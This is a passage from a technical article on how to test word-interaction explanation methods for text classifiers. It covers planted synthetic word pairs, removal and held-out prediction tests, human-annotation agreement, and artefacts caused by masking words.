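| Random forest | 0.944 | 0.042 |
| Boosted trees | 0.943 | 0.038 |
| Neural network | 0.948 | 0.012 |

Oh computed the index over all coalitions in every case, and it made no mistakes on the true functions. The lower precision on the trained models therefore comes mostly from the models, which had learned small interactions that the functions don't contain. Adjusting k-SII to score 1.000 on the random forest would make it less accurate about the interactions the forest learned.

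Models can also ignore something that is in the data. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, the boosted trees used the copy so little that Oh's method labelled it inactive in 72 per cent of cases. A text classifier may likewise make little use of one of two words that nearly always occur together. The benchmark contains only tabular data, so its precision figures don't measure how well the index works on text, but what any trained classifier has learned can differ from what is in its data.

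*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer can't score texts of every length by adding up word weights. Attention takes a weighted average of the words, and the attention weights always sum to 1. In the paper's simplified transformer, which ignores word positions, the texts "good" and "good good" therefore produce the same average and the same score. If that score is 2.0 and a blank text scores 0, the discrete derivative of the two words is 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 0 = −2.0, whereas under the additive rule it would be 0.

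Leemann and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained on film reviews, whose log-odds for two joined passages are not the sum of its log-odds for each passage. The proof compares texts of different lengths, so it is most relevant when words are removed by deleting them. When they are replaced with a mask token, the length stays constant and the proof doesn't rule out an additive classifier. Even so, training a transformer on labels from a rule without interactions doesn't guarantee that the transformer has none.

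The next table shows how a detector is misgraded when the data serve as the answer key for the model.

| In the data's rule | In the trained model | Detector reports | Grade from the data | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | nothing | miss | correct |
| yes | no | interaction | correct | false alarm |
| no | yes | interaction | false alarm | correct |
| no | yes | nothing | correct | miss |

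The second row describes the most dangerous case for work on text. The convolutional network misclassified "this movie was not bad", so a detector that reported that "not" reverses "bad" would match the data but be wrong about the classifier.

### Planting a word pair in a sentiment classifier

A planted pair narrows the gap between data and model because it affects the labels so strongly that one can check whether the classifier learned it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets this way, and they recommend testing new attribution methods against such known answers before relying on them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed recipe for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They added artificial tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let certain combinations of these tokens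 determine the label.

In one version, a token indicated the label only if a second special token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. The synthetic examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger. Bastings and colleagues also put one of the two tokens alone into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, so the classifier couldn't rely on either token by itself.

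On test texts that all contained a planted shortcut, classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time on the same texts, which shows that no other words revealed the label. Training with the shortcut reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Their results cover only single-word scores, and they mention that interaction methods still need to be tested. But the results show why the planted rule should involve a pair. Multiplying the gradient by the input found single planted tokens in LSTMs with perfect precision, but when the label depended on a token in context, precision dropped to 0.76 on short film reviews and 0.35 on long ones.

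The choice of replacement token also mattered. On short reviews with the token-in-context rule, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.88 when an unknown-word token replaced the removed words and 0.62 when a mask token did. For the ordered pair, the precisions were 0.77 and 0.78. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little.

To test an interaction index, an analyst can adapt the recipe by using four invented words. Each synthetic review contains either "velk" or "sorn" and either "dorn" or "pell", at random positions, and the combination determines the label.

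| | dorn | pell |
|---|---|---|
| velk | positive | negative |
| sorn | negative | positive |

With equal numbers of all four combinations, each word occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so only the pair is informative about the label. For a dataset of 10,000 reviews, 2,000 synthetic ones would match the proportion that Bastings and colleagues used. Other reviews should contain just one of the words and keep their original labels.

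Because this rule overrides the rest of the review, the pair's correct interaction value depends on the other words. Suppose the classifier gives log-odds of +4 to any review containing both "velk" and "dorn", and ignores either word alone. If the review would otherwise score −2, the discrete derivative is 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 6. If it would otherwise score +2, the derivative is 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. The pair also cancels the effect of words like "terrible", so it interacts with them as well. The override is a good test of whether the index ranks the planted pair first, but not of whether it gets the size of the interaction right.

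To test the estimated size of an interaction, the analyst can plant a shift in the data instead. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), on audits of language models' survey answers, does this with a benchmark that starts from real answers, removes any interactions and then adds some of known size. For reviews, the analyst trains an ordinary classifier and records its log-odds for each review. The analyst then adds 3.0 to the log-odds of every review that contains both "velk" and "dorn", and draws new labels at random from the resulting probabilities. A review at −2.0 has a 12 per cent chance of a positive label without the pair and a 73 per cent chance with it. In the new data, the pair interacts by exactly 3.0 in every context.

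The new classifier may have learned a smaller shift than the one in the data. Because the words are planted, the analyst can easily measure the learned shift without masks by scoring a held-out review with both words inserted, with each one alone, and in its original form. If the scores are +0.4, −1.8, −2.0 and −1.9, the discrete derivative is 0.4 + 1.8 + 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.3. This is the correct value for this classifier in the full context, apart from any effect of moving the other words by a place or two. A detector that reports 3.0 matches the data but overstates the classifier's interaction by 0.7.

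The test also needs a classifier with no planted interaction. The analyst trains it on the same reviews with the same inserted words, but assigns the labels without regard to the pair. Any strong interaction that the detector reports between "velk" and "dorn" in this classifier is suspect, and scoring the four real texts will show whether the classifier learned the interaction by accident. *LLM GerryMandering* includes datasets without planted interactions for a similar reason. Training each version at least five times would show how much the results vary from one trained network to another.

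For each test review, the analyst should record the planted pair's rank by absolute value among all pairs, and how far its derivative in the full context is from the value measured without masks. A high-ranking pair that nobody planted may still be a real interaction, because the classifier also learned from ordinary reviews and may well combine "not" and "good". The detector may find "velk" and "dorn" but miss such a pair, because the invented words occur nowhere else in English and their joint effect is unusually strong and regular. Repeating the test with common words and a shift of 0.5 would show how weak an interaction can be before the detector misses it.

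## Testing whether the interactions predict the classifier's behaviour

Planting "velk" and "dorn" tests a detector on a classifier trained for that purpose. In a deployed classifier the true interactions are unknown, but one can still check whether the measured interactions predict its scores on inputs that were not used to measure them.

### Predicting unseen masked sentences

The most direct check is to fit two formulas to the scores of sampled coalitions and compare how well they predict the scores of new ones. The first formula has a constant and a term for each word, and the second also has a term for each pair of words. If the pair terms describe something the classifier does, the second formula should predict better. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the scores that a formula explains.

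The example game is small enough to do this by hand. Its sixteen scores have a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 2.165. When all coalitions count equally, each word and each pair accounts for a separate part of the variance. A word's part is its squared Banzhaf value divided by 4, and a pair's part is its squared BII divided by 16.

| Term | Calculation | Variance explained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
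| not | 2.35²/4 | 1.381 | 63.8% |
| good | 0.8²/4 | 0.160 | 7.4% |
| all, that (two words) | 2 × 0.3²/4 | 0.045 | 2.1% |
| not + good | 2.7²/16 | 0.456 | 21.0% |
| other five pairs | (3 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.3²)/16 | 0.079 | 3.6% |
| three or more words | remainder | 0.045 | 2.1% |

Single-word terms explain 73 per cent of the variance in the classifier's output. Adding the interaction between "not" and "good" raises this to 94 per cent, and including all the pairs raises it to 98 per cent. The "not"–"good" interaction explains almost three times as much of the variance as "good" does by itself.

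A formula with a high R² over all coalitions can still predict the full sentence poorly. The classifier gives the full sentence a score of −0.20. The formula with only single words predicts −0.58, adding the pair "not" and "good" changes this to −1.25, and adding the other pairs brings it back to −0.65. The single-word formula explains the least variance but is the closest here, because "all that" softens the negation through an effect of all four words together, which pair terms can't represent. The prediction error is therefore worth reporting separately for coalitions with only a few words missing.

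The percentages above come from the same coalitions that determined the coefficients. That is harmless in this game because those are all the coalitions it has. When a formula is fitted to only a sample of coalitions, extra terms always improve the fit to that sample, even if they describe no real effect. A 20-word sentence has 210 words and pairs. If its scores were pure noise, a formula with all 210 terms fitted to 400 coalitions would still have an expected R² of 210/399 = 0.53, against 20/399 = 0.05 for single words. On new coalitions, the 210-term formula would typically have an R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the mean. In a real classifier's scores, effects of three or more words act much like noise for a formula that stops at pairs. This is why Kang and colleagues tested each explanation on 10,000 new masks.

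The check works for the pairs as a group and for very strong pairs, but is insensitive to weak ones. To test one pair, the analyst drops its term, refits the formula and measures how much worse it predicts held-out data. If the scores have a variance of 1, a pair with a BII of 0.3 explains 0.3²/16 = 0.0056 of that variance, or about half a per cent.

### Removal tests

Researchers more often remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. The standard measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

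$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[p(\hat y_i\mid x_i)-p(\hat y_i\mid x_i^{(k)})\Bigr].$$

Here ŷᵢ is the label that the classifier predicts for text i, and the second probability is for the text without its top k per cent of words. Although AOPC is named after the area over a curve, papers on text often report a single point of the curve, such as k = 20. A related measure replaces the same words with padding and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Papers call it the log-odds score, although it is a change in log-probability. A higher AOPC and a lower log-odds score both mean that the removed or replaced words mattered more.

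The classifier in the example game gives the full sentence a 0.55 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers that probability to 0.07, so the drop is 0.48 and the log score is −2.07. The actual log-odds of "negative" fall by 2.8.

Chen and colleagues used both measures to test HEDGE, their method for splitting reviews into phrases. With BERT on SST reviews and k = 20, HEDGE had an AOPC of 0.479, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out, which ranks each word by the drop caused by removing it alone. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when fewer words were removed, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because its criterion matches the metric. When only one word is removed, leave-one-out must do at least as well, provided both methods remove the word in the same way, because it picks the word whose removal causes the largest drop. HEDGE also ranks words by the classifier's confidence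 in each word alone, so the test provides little evidence about the interactions that HEDGE uses to split the text.

Kang and colleagues used a removal test that does involve the interactions. They searched for the set of words whose removal would change the score most according to the fitted formula, removed that set, and measured the real change. But a formula without pair terms can also do well on this test. For sets of two words in the example game, the best-fitting formulas with and without pair terms both predict the largest change from removing "not" and either "all" or "that". Removing either pair raises the real score from −0.2 to 2.0, so the test gives both formulas the same result.

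### The asymmetric Shapley interaction value

Lu and colleagues rely on removal tests to support a directed interaction index, the asymmetric Shapley interaction value. Their motivation is that one word may influence another more than the other way round. In "very funny", they argue, "funny" changes what "very" contributes more than "very" changes what "funny" contributes. The index takes a random order in which word j comes before word i. It compares what i adds to all the words before it with what i would add if j were missing:

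$$\phi_j(i)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr)-\bigl(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where T contains the other words before i.

For two single words, this index is the same in both directions. Adding "not" next to "good" lowers the score by 4.0, while adding "good" next to "not" lowers it by only 1.0. But the formula also subtracts each word's effect without the other, which leaves the ordinary discrete derivative, −3.0 both ways. The derivative's weight depends only on the size of the context, so swapping i and j changes nothing. For "not" and "good" in the example game, the index is −2.40. The weights are the mirror image of Shapley-Taylor's, with half the total on the full context.

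By definition, the interaction between two words is the same in both directions, but the published values differ. In "you might not buy the ideas", the interaction of "not" and "might" is 0.0444 in one direction and 0.0149 in the other. This difference must come from sampling error or from the implementation. Lu and colleagues used 500 samples per interaction.

They tested the index on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with accuracies between 91 and 97 per cent, using 1,000 short film reviews from SST-2 and 100 Yelp reviews of under 100 words. The table gives the AOPC for removing the top 20 per cent of words. SOC stands for Sampling and Occlusion, and Bivariate Shapley is another directed index.

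| Method | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| SOC | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.055 |
| Archipelago | 0.106 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| SII | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Asymmetric, random words | 0.193 | 0.429 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| Asymmetric, padding | 0.148 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.061 |
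| Asymmetric, general language model | 0.156 | 0.305 | 0.116 | 0.153 |
| Asymmetric, model of the classifier's data | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.121 | 0.106 |

The asymmetric index beats every other method with all four replacements, and does so on the log score too. The advantage can't come from direction, because the index averages the same discrete derivatives as the SII and differs only in giving more weight to large contexts.

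The comparison also depends on how each method's scores become a ranking of words. For the pairwise methods, Lu and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. Here the words are the pages and the interactions are the strengths of the links between them. A word ranks high if other high-ranking words have strong links to it. PageRank uses the strength of a link as the chance of following it, so a negative strength makes no sense. In "you might not buy the ideas", 12 of the 15 SII scores are negative, compared with 7 of the 30 asymmetric ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that negative scores make the PageRank ranking misleading for Bivariate Shapley, and the same objection applies to the SII.

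The baseline scores are a further reason for doubt. HEDGE has an AOPC of 0.065 for BERT on SST-2 in this table but 0.479 in the paper that introduced it, with the same share of words removed. Different samples of reviews are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Even leave-one-out has a far higher AOPC in the earlier paper than the asymmetric index has in this table.

### Why removal grades words and not pairs

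Even a flawless version of this experiment would test a ranking of words. Suppose an analyst has the exact BII of all six pairs in the example game and must choose one word to remove. The analyst could rank the words by summing the absolute values of each word's interactions, which gives roughly the same order as PageRank on an undirected graph with positive links. "Good" gets 2.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.9 and "not" gets 2.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.3, so the analyst removes "good". The probability of "negative" then rises from 0.55 to 0.73, and the removal score is −0.18.

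The analyst can instead keep the signs. For the label "negative", every interaction changes sign, and the sums are 2.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 2.1 for "not" and 2.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.5 for "good". The analyst therefore removes "not" and scores +0.48. Both conversions use the same correct interactions, but only one passes the test.

A wrong explanation can just as easily pass the test. In a 20-word sentence, the ranking reduces 190 interactions to an order of 20 words, and the test uses only the top four words. An explanation that paired each of those four words with the wrong partner could still get a perfect score. Plain Shapley or Banzhaf values for individual words could too, although they don't measure any pair.

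A removal test for a pair of words needs the classifier's scores for four inputs: the full sentence, the sentence without each word in turn, and the sentence without both. The pair's discrete derivative in the full context is calculated from the same four scores, so the test would repeat part of the interaction measurement.

### Tests aimed at combinations

HEDGE starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the interaction between the parts is weakest. It then cuts one of the parts in the same way, and so on until only single words are left. To measure the interaction between two parts, it computes the SII with only their neighbouring phrases as context. For an LSTM given "a waste of good performance", HEDGE kept "waste of good" together, and "waste" turned "of good" negative. However, HEDGE defines the weakest interaction as the lowest signed value, so it makes some of its first cuts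 at strong negative interactions.

Chen and colleagues designed a cohesion score for the phrases that HEDGE finds. They take the most important phrase out of the text and put its words back one by one at random positions. The score is the average fall in the probability of the predicted label over 100 such shuffles. If the classifier depends on how the words combine, scattering them should lower that probability, even though every word is still in the text.

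| Method and classifier | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, convolutional network | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |

ACD builds phrases from the bottom up with contextual decomposition. HEDGE's phrases were slightly more cohesive than ACD's on the LSTM. They were much more cohesive in BERT than in the other networks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT uses context more. The experiment lacks a control that scatters an unimportant phrase of the same length. It is needed because BERT may be more sensitive to word order everywhere, and because the scattered words also break up other phrases where they land. With that control, the cohesion score would be a useful test because it needs no masks, but it can't detect an interaction that doesn't depend on word order.

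In *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) tested phrases differently, using a BERT classifier that detected hate speech with 90 per cent accuracy. Like Integrated Hessians, Integrated Directional Gradients follows a path from zero vectors to the real text. Along the path, it measures how the output responds when all the words of a phrase change together. It scores only the phrases in a parse tree, and a phrase's final value includes the values of the smaller phrases inside it.

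The thesis extends two common measures to these phrases. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when padding replaces every part that scores above a threshold. Sufficiency is the fall when only those parts remain. Ballestero Ribó computed both at every threshold and level of the tree, and summarised each as an area, defined so that higher is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness area | Sufficiency area |
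|---|---|---|
| Integrated Directional Gradients, words | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients, words | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SHAP, words | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Directional Gradients, phrases | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The thesis takes the rise from 0.08 to 0.13 as a sign that phrase scores capture the classifier's dependencies better. But padding over a phrase removes several words at once, and removing more words usually causes a larger fall. The averages give less weight to levels with long phrases, which reduces the problem but doesn't equalise the number of words removed.

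A high phrase score also doesn't imply an interaction. Before normalisation, the score is the sum of the words' Integrated Gradients scores divided by the length of their combined change in embedding. Suppose a classifier adds 2 for each of two words, and each word's embedding changes by a length of 1. Each word scores 2, and the pair scores 4/√2 ≈ 2.83, although the words don't interact. The phrase metrics test whether phrases affect the classifier's output, and a phrase can do so through the separate effects of its words.

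*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, with the number of removed tokens made equal. It used BERT and BART, another transformer, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether evidence supports a claim. Removing the top single tokens changed the predicted label most often, while keeping only the top span pairs preserved it most often. This may be because, when a label depends on two phrases together, removing either can change the label, but preserving it requires keeping both. How a method ranks against others can therefore depend on whether a paper reports the results of removing the top features or of keeping only them.

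Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the classifier, with the explanation added to its input. Span pairs improved the imitation most. This tests whether the explanations help predict the classifier's behaviour, but they explain the label the classifier chose, so the choice of words may reveal that label even if the interactions are wrong.

### Agreement with people

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, asked people which interactions ought to matter. Their dataset, SpanEx, contains 7,071 examples from the same two tasks. For each example, three annotators who knew the correct label linked phrases in one text to phrases in the other. For the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", they would mark "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking" as opposites, which together explain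 the label "contradiction".

Ray Choudhury and colleagues then removed the marked phrases from the input of six BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and divided the fall in probability by the number of tokens removed. They compared this with two baselines, removing two random phrases and removing one marked phrase with one random phrase. Removing the shortest marked phrases of the relevant type caused a larger fall per token than removing two random phrases, on every label in both datasets. It also caused a larger fall than the mixed baseline, except for entailment in the sentence-pair task. The effect was larger where all three annotators agreed. Removing longer marked phrases caused a smaller fall per token, and in fact-checking the fall was mostly smaller than the baselines', perhaps because long phrases contain many irrelevant words.

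These results show that the classifiers use the words people consider important, but they aren't evidence that those words interact. As with group ablation, an additive classifier would give the same result, because removing two important phrases lowers its score more than removing one important phrase and a random one.

Agreement with people is evidence of plausibility because the annotators describe the task and never see how the classifier works. The hate-speech thesis clearly shows that the most plausible method can also be the least faithful. At word level, Integrated Directional Gradients agreed best with the words that annotators had highlighted, with an average precision-recall area of 0.81 against 0.77 for SHAP and 0.75 for Integrated Gradients, but it was the least faithful of the three on both removal measures.

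The annotations may not describe interactions. SPEX's strongest interactions matched the sentences that people had labelled as necessary for answering a question, but those labels form a flat list. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions whether such a list can validate interactions, since it doesn't record which items work together.

Another test of an explanation is whether people can guess the classifier's prediction from it. Chen and colleagues showed nine annotators the top phrase for each of 100 film reviews. With an LSTM, guesses from HEDGE's phrases were right 89 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for LIME and 82 per cent for leave-one-out. With BERT, HEDGE's figure fell to 75 per cent. HEDGE picks the phrase that the classifier labels most confidently in isolation, so the guesses mainly measure how often people give that phrase the same label as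 the classifier. They may agree less often with BERT, but that wouldn't make HEDGE's explanations of BERT less faithful.

Disagreement between a model and human annotations can be more informative than agreement. On fact-checking, two BERT models responded least to the interactions that people had marked for refuted claims and for claims without enough evidence. Their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were 86.2 and 87.2 per cent on the whole test set but only 68.9 and 46.8 per cent on the SpanEx examples. Four other models scored above 81 per cent on those examples. The two models' weak response to the marked interactions coincided with poor performance that their overall scores did not show.

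The evidence comes from only two models, and the way the annotated texts were prepared could have caused both problems. But the case shows why an analyst shouldn't adjust a detector until its output matches human annotations. If a classifier ignores the difference between "women" and "men", a faithful detector's output will differ from the annotations. When the two differ, the analyst should first check the classifier's predictions on examples that depend on the marked pair, since the detector or an incomplete annotation could also explain a missing interaction.

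### The same masks in the detector and the test

Most of these tests share a weakness with the detectors they check, because both replace words with a placeholder token. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 new masks for each text, which remove new combinations of words but replace them with the same token as in the original measurement. HEDGE uses padding both to measure interactions and to compute its log score. Ballestero Ribó also replaces words with padding in the phrase tests, but warns that such inputs may be so unlike real text that they mislead the evaluation. The AOPC deletes words instead, and only the cohesion score keeps them all.

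Suppose a classifier adds up the effects of the words and subtracts 0.25 times the square of the number of masks. Ordinary sentences contain no masks, so the classifier has no interactions on them. On masked text, the discrete derivative of every pair is −0.25 × (0 − 1 − 1 + 4) = −0.5 in the full context, and the same in every other context. A formula with pair terms predicts the score of every unseen coalition exactly, which a formula with only single-word terms can't do. The interactions would therefore pass the held-out test with an R² of 1, even though all of them come from the masks.

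## Separating the classifier's interactions from artefacts of masking

The classifier that subtracts 0.25 times the square of the number of masks is an extreme case of a general problem. Three of the four scores in a discrete derivative come from texts with missing words when every other word is present, and all four do in any other context. A masking artefact is a measured interaction caused by the classifier's reaction to words being removed, rather than by how it uses the words together. These artefacts are easy to derive, and the derivation shows which ones an analyst can remove.

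### Interactions from the number of masks alone

Suppose a classifier adds up word effects, and masks shift its score by an amount that depends only on how many words are left. If word i has the effect aᵢ and the shift is h(t) when t of the n words are present, the value function is

$$v(T)=\sum_{i\in T}a_i+h(|T|).$$

The word effects cancel in the discrete derivative, which leaves h(t+2) − 2h(t+1) + h(t) in a context of t words. The SII is the mean of this expression over the n − 1 context sizes. Most of the terms cancel when one adds them up:

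$$\mathrm{SII}_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}\bigl[h(t+2)-2h(t+1)+h(t)\bigr]=\frac{h(n)-h(n-1)-h(1)+h(0)}{n-1}.$$

Every pair gets the same value, whatever its words are. The numerator is the shift from restoring the last missing word minus the shift from restoring a single word to a blank text.

In a ten-word sentence where no words interact, masking might still change the log-odds by h(t) = −3(1 − t/10)², where t is the number of words left unmasked. This lowers the log-odds by 3.0 when every word is masked and by 0.75 when half are. Then h(10) = 0, h(9) = −0.03, h(1) = −2.43 and h(0) = −3, so the SII of every pair is (0 + 0.03 + 2.43 − 3)/9 = −0.06. That is too small to report for any one pair, but the 45 pairs add up to −2.7, which is as large as the BII of "not" and "good" in the example game.

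The result depends on the shape of h more than on its size. In each row below, the masks lower the score of a blank ten-word text by 3.0.

| How masks lower the score | Derivative in the full sentence | SII | BII |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 0.3 for each mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| by 0.03 times the square of the number of masks | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| by 3.0, but only when the text is blank | 0 | −0.33 | −0.012 |
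| by 3.0 as soon as there is any mask | +3.0 | +0.33 | +0.012 |

A constant loss per mask adds 0.3 to the Shapley value of every word but does not affect the pair interactions. In the third row, the blank text's strange score alone gives all 45 pairs an SII of −0.33. The BII hardly changes, because the blank text affects only one of its 256 contexts. In the last row, a classifier that reacts to the mere presence of a mask produces its largest artefact in the full sentence, so relying on that context alone is risky.

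Artefacts are harder to recognise when they differ between pairs. Suppose masks make the classifier less confident, so that it multiplies the sum of the word effects by the share of words present:

$$v(T)=\frac{|T|}{n}\sum_{i\in T}a_i.$$

On the complete sentence, this classifier only adds up the words' contributions. On masked text, however, the discrete derivative of any pair is (aᵢ + aⱼ)/n in every context. If "superb" and "moving" are worth 2.0 each in a ten-word review and the other words are worth nothing, their interaction is +0.40. The interaction of either word with any neutral word is +0.20, and that of two neutral words is 0. The two most important words therefore form the top-ranked pair, as people expect.

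The replacement can also change the size of a real interaction. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the function w(x − 2)(y − 3) with the input x = 3, y = 4 as an example. If missing inputs are replaced with x = 2 and y = 3, the only effect is an interaction of w between the two inputs. If both are replaced with 1, the interaction becomes 6w, and single-input effects of −4w and −3w appear. More generally, they prove that m wrong replacement values can make one joint effect look like as many as 2ᵐ separate ones.

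Ren and colleagues conclude that the right replacement is the one that gives the simplest explanation, and they developed a way to learn it. On two sets of small images, the learned replacement left fewer spurious effects than black, average or sampled pixels. However, they scored the methods by much the same criterion they had trained theirs to satisfy. Also, a real classifier may combine many words, and a replacement chosen for simplicity would tend to hide that.

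### Subtracting the average pair score

If a count-only artefact gives every pair the same score, subtracting the average pair score removes it. To find out what else the subtraction removes, write V(t) for the mean score of all coalitions of t words. Averaged over all pairs and all contexts of size t, the discrete derivative is V(t+2) − 2V(t+1) + V(t), and this holds for every classifier. The average SII is therefore

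$$\frac{V(n)-V(n-1)-V(1)+V(0)}{n-1}.$$

In the example game, V(4) = −0.2, V(3) = −0.6, V(1) = 0.25 and V(0) = 0, which gives an average SII score of 0.15/3 = 0.05. This matches the six SII scores, which sum to 0.30. The analyst can compute the average exactly from 2n + 2 model calls: the full text, the blank text, each word alone and each text with one word missing.

The formula can remove real interactions along with artefacts. If a review consists of ten words of praise and each further word adds 0.06 less than the one before, every pair has a real interaction of −0.06, and subtracting the average removes it. The masked scores have the same curvature as those of the classifier with h(t) = −3(1 − t/10)², so curvature alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

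If one pair of 45 interacts by −2.7 and the others don't interact, the average is again −0.06. Subtracting it changes the strong pair to −2.64 and gives the other 44 pairs a false interaction of +0.06. The median is better here because it is 0 when only one pair interacts and −0.06 when the masks shift all 45. But the median also works only if most pairs have no real interaction, which is not the case in short sentences. The median BII in the example game is 0.45, and subtracting it would turn the +0.30 between "not" and "all" into −0.15. It is safer to report the raw scores with their median than to publish only the corrected scores.

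### Missingness bias in trained networks

The artefacts above are invented, but trained networks do react to missing input. Jain, Salman and colleagues named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) and studied it in image classifiers. When they blacked out square patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated labels. These included "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", objects that resemble the pattern of black squares. The labels changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

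They then ran LIME on the same network, filling the missing patches with each of eight colours in turn. The patches LIME ranked highest with one colour agreed with those for another colour hardly more than random choices would. A removal test didn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, because removing the patches LIME had chosen for this network changed its predictions about as fast as removing patches chosen for a different network or at random.

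A vision transformer did much better. It processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could drop the missing ones and leave the rest with their original position codes. Its predictions mostly stayed the same, and LIME's explanations of them passed the removal test. The explanations also agreed perfectly across colours, but that isn't evidence, because a dropped patch has no colour.

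The equivalent for text is an attention mask that keeps the position numbers. Jain and colleagues treat removing words from a sentence as easy compared with removing objects from a photograph, but the accuracy drops Hase and colleagues measured on BERT and RoBERTa suggest this is too optimistic.

Hase and colleagues also explain why such reactions are a problem even though the classifier really has them. In their example, somebody trains BERT on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then explains it with mask tokens. Each word's importance is its score minus the score of a mask, which appeared in none of the training examples. The mask's score depends on the network's starting weights and training settings, not on anything it learned about sentiment. Readers expect an explanation to show how the model learned to use the words, but these importance scores also depend on the random seed.

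Their remedy is to train the classifier on masked text. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On masked text, it made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate and almost removed the differences between replacements. The explanation scores changed as well. On one question-answering dataset, the fall in confidence after removing the most important words, found by random search, shrank from 56 to 32 points, so the earlier fall was partly a reaction to strange input.

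### The claim that the bias is superficial

Retraining takes a lot of compute and is impossible for a model available only through an API. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that it is often unnecessary because the bias is in the model's output and a simple correction there removes it. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to its logits z. It learns W and b from pairs of complete and masked texts, so that the corrected prediction for the masked text matches the original prediction for the complete one. With m classes, MCal learns only m² + m parameters, and the training problem is convex, so every local optimum is global. The recommended version learns a separate W and b for each masking rate.

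They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete texts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where p is a class's share of the predictions for complete texts and q is its share for masked ones. If a sentiment classifier calls half of the complete reviews positive and 80 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. Equal shares give 0.

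The language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions. A made-up placeholder word replaced each removed word. The table gives the bias averaged over masking rates up to 90 per cent.

| Correction | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| fine-tuning on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
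| hiding the words with an attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal, one formula per masking rate | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

With four options, a bias of 0.161 is about what you would get if one option's share rose from 25 to 51 per cent and the others shrank equally. MCal nearly eliminated this bias. The attention mask needs no training and helped a lot on one dataset and moderately on the other, so it is worth trying first on a model you can run locally.

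This is good evidence that a correction that takes little compute can restore the class shares, but weaker evidence that the bias is superficial. For images, Sridhar and colleagues tested a vision transformer, the type of network that Jain and colleagues had found was least affected. If a network's predictions no longer depend on the visible part of the picture, a linear formula on its logits can't recover the lost information. The comparison with retraining is also inconclusive. Fine-tuning left the bias on MedQA slightly higher than before, which may be a fault of that training run, and in longer runs on tabular data retraining sometimes beat MCal. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with a single formula for all masking rates usually did worse than retraining, and they acknowledge that the bias may be harder to remove from other kinds of model.

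The measure doesn't reliably detect interactions caused by masking. A constant loss per mask can skew the class shares badly without creating any interactions. The classifier that loses confidence with each mask never changes the sign of a score, so it predicts the same labels as a purely additive classifier, but it has interactions of 0.40. The measure also can't reach zero under complete masking. Blank texts of the same length are identical and all get the same label, so the bias for two balanced classes is ln 2 = 0.69 for any classifier.

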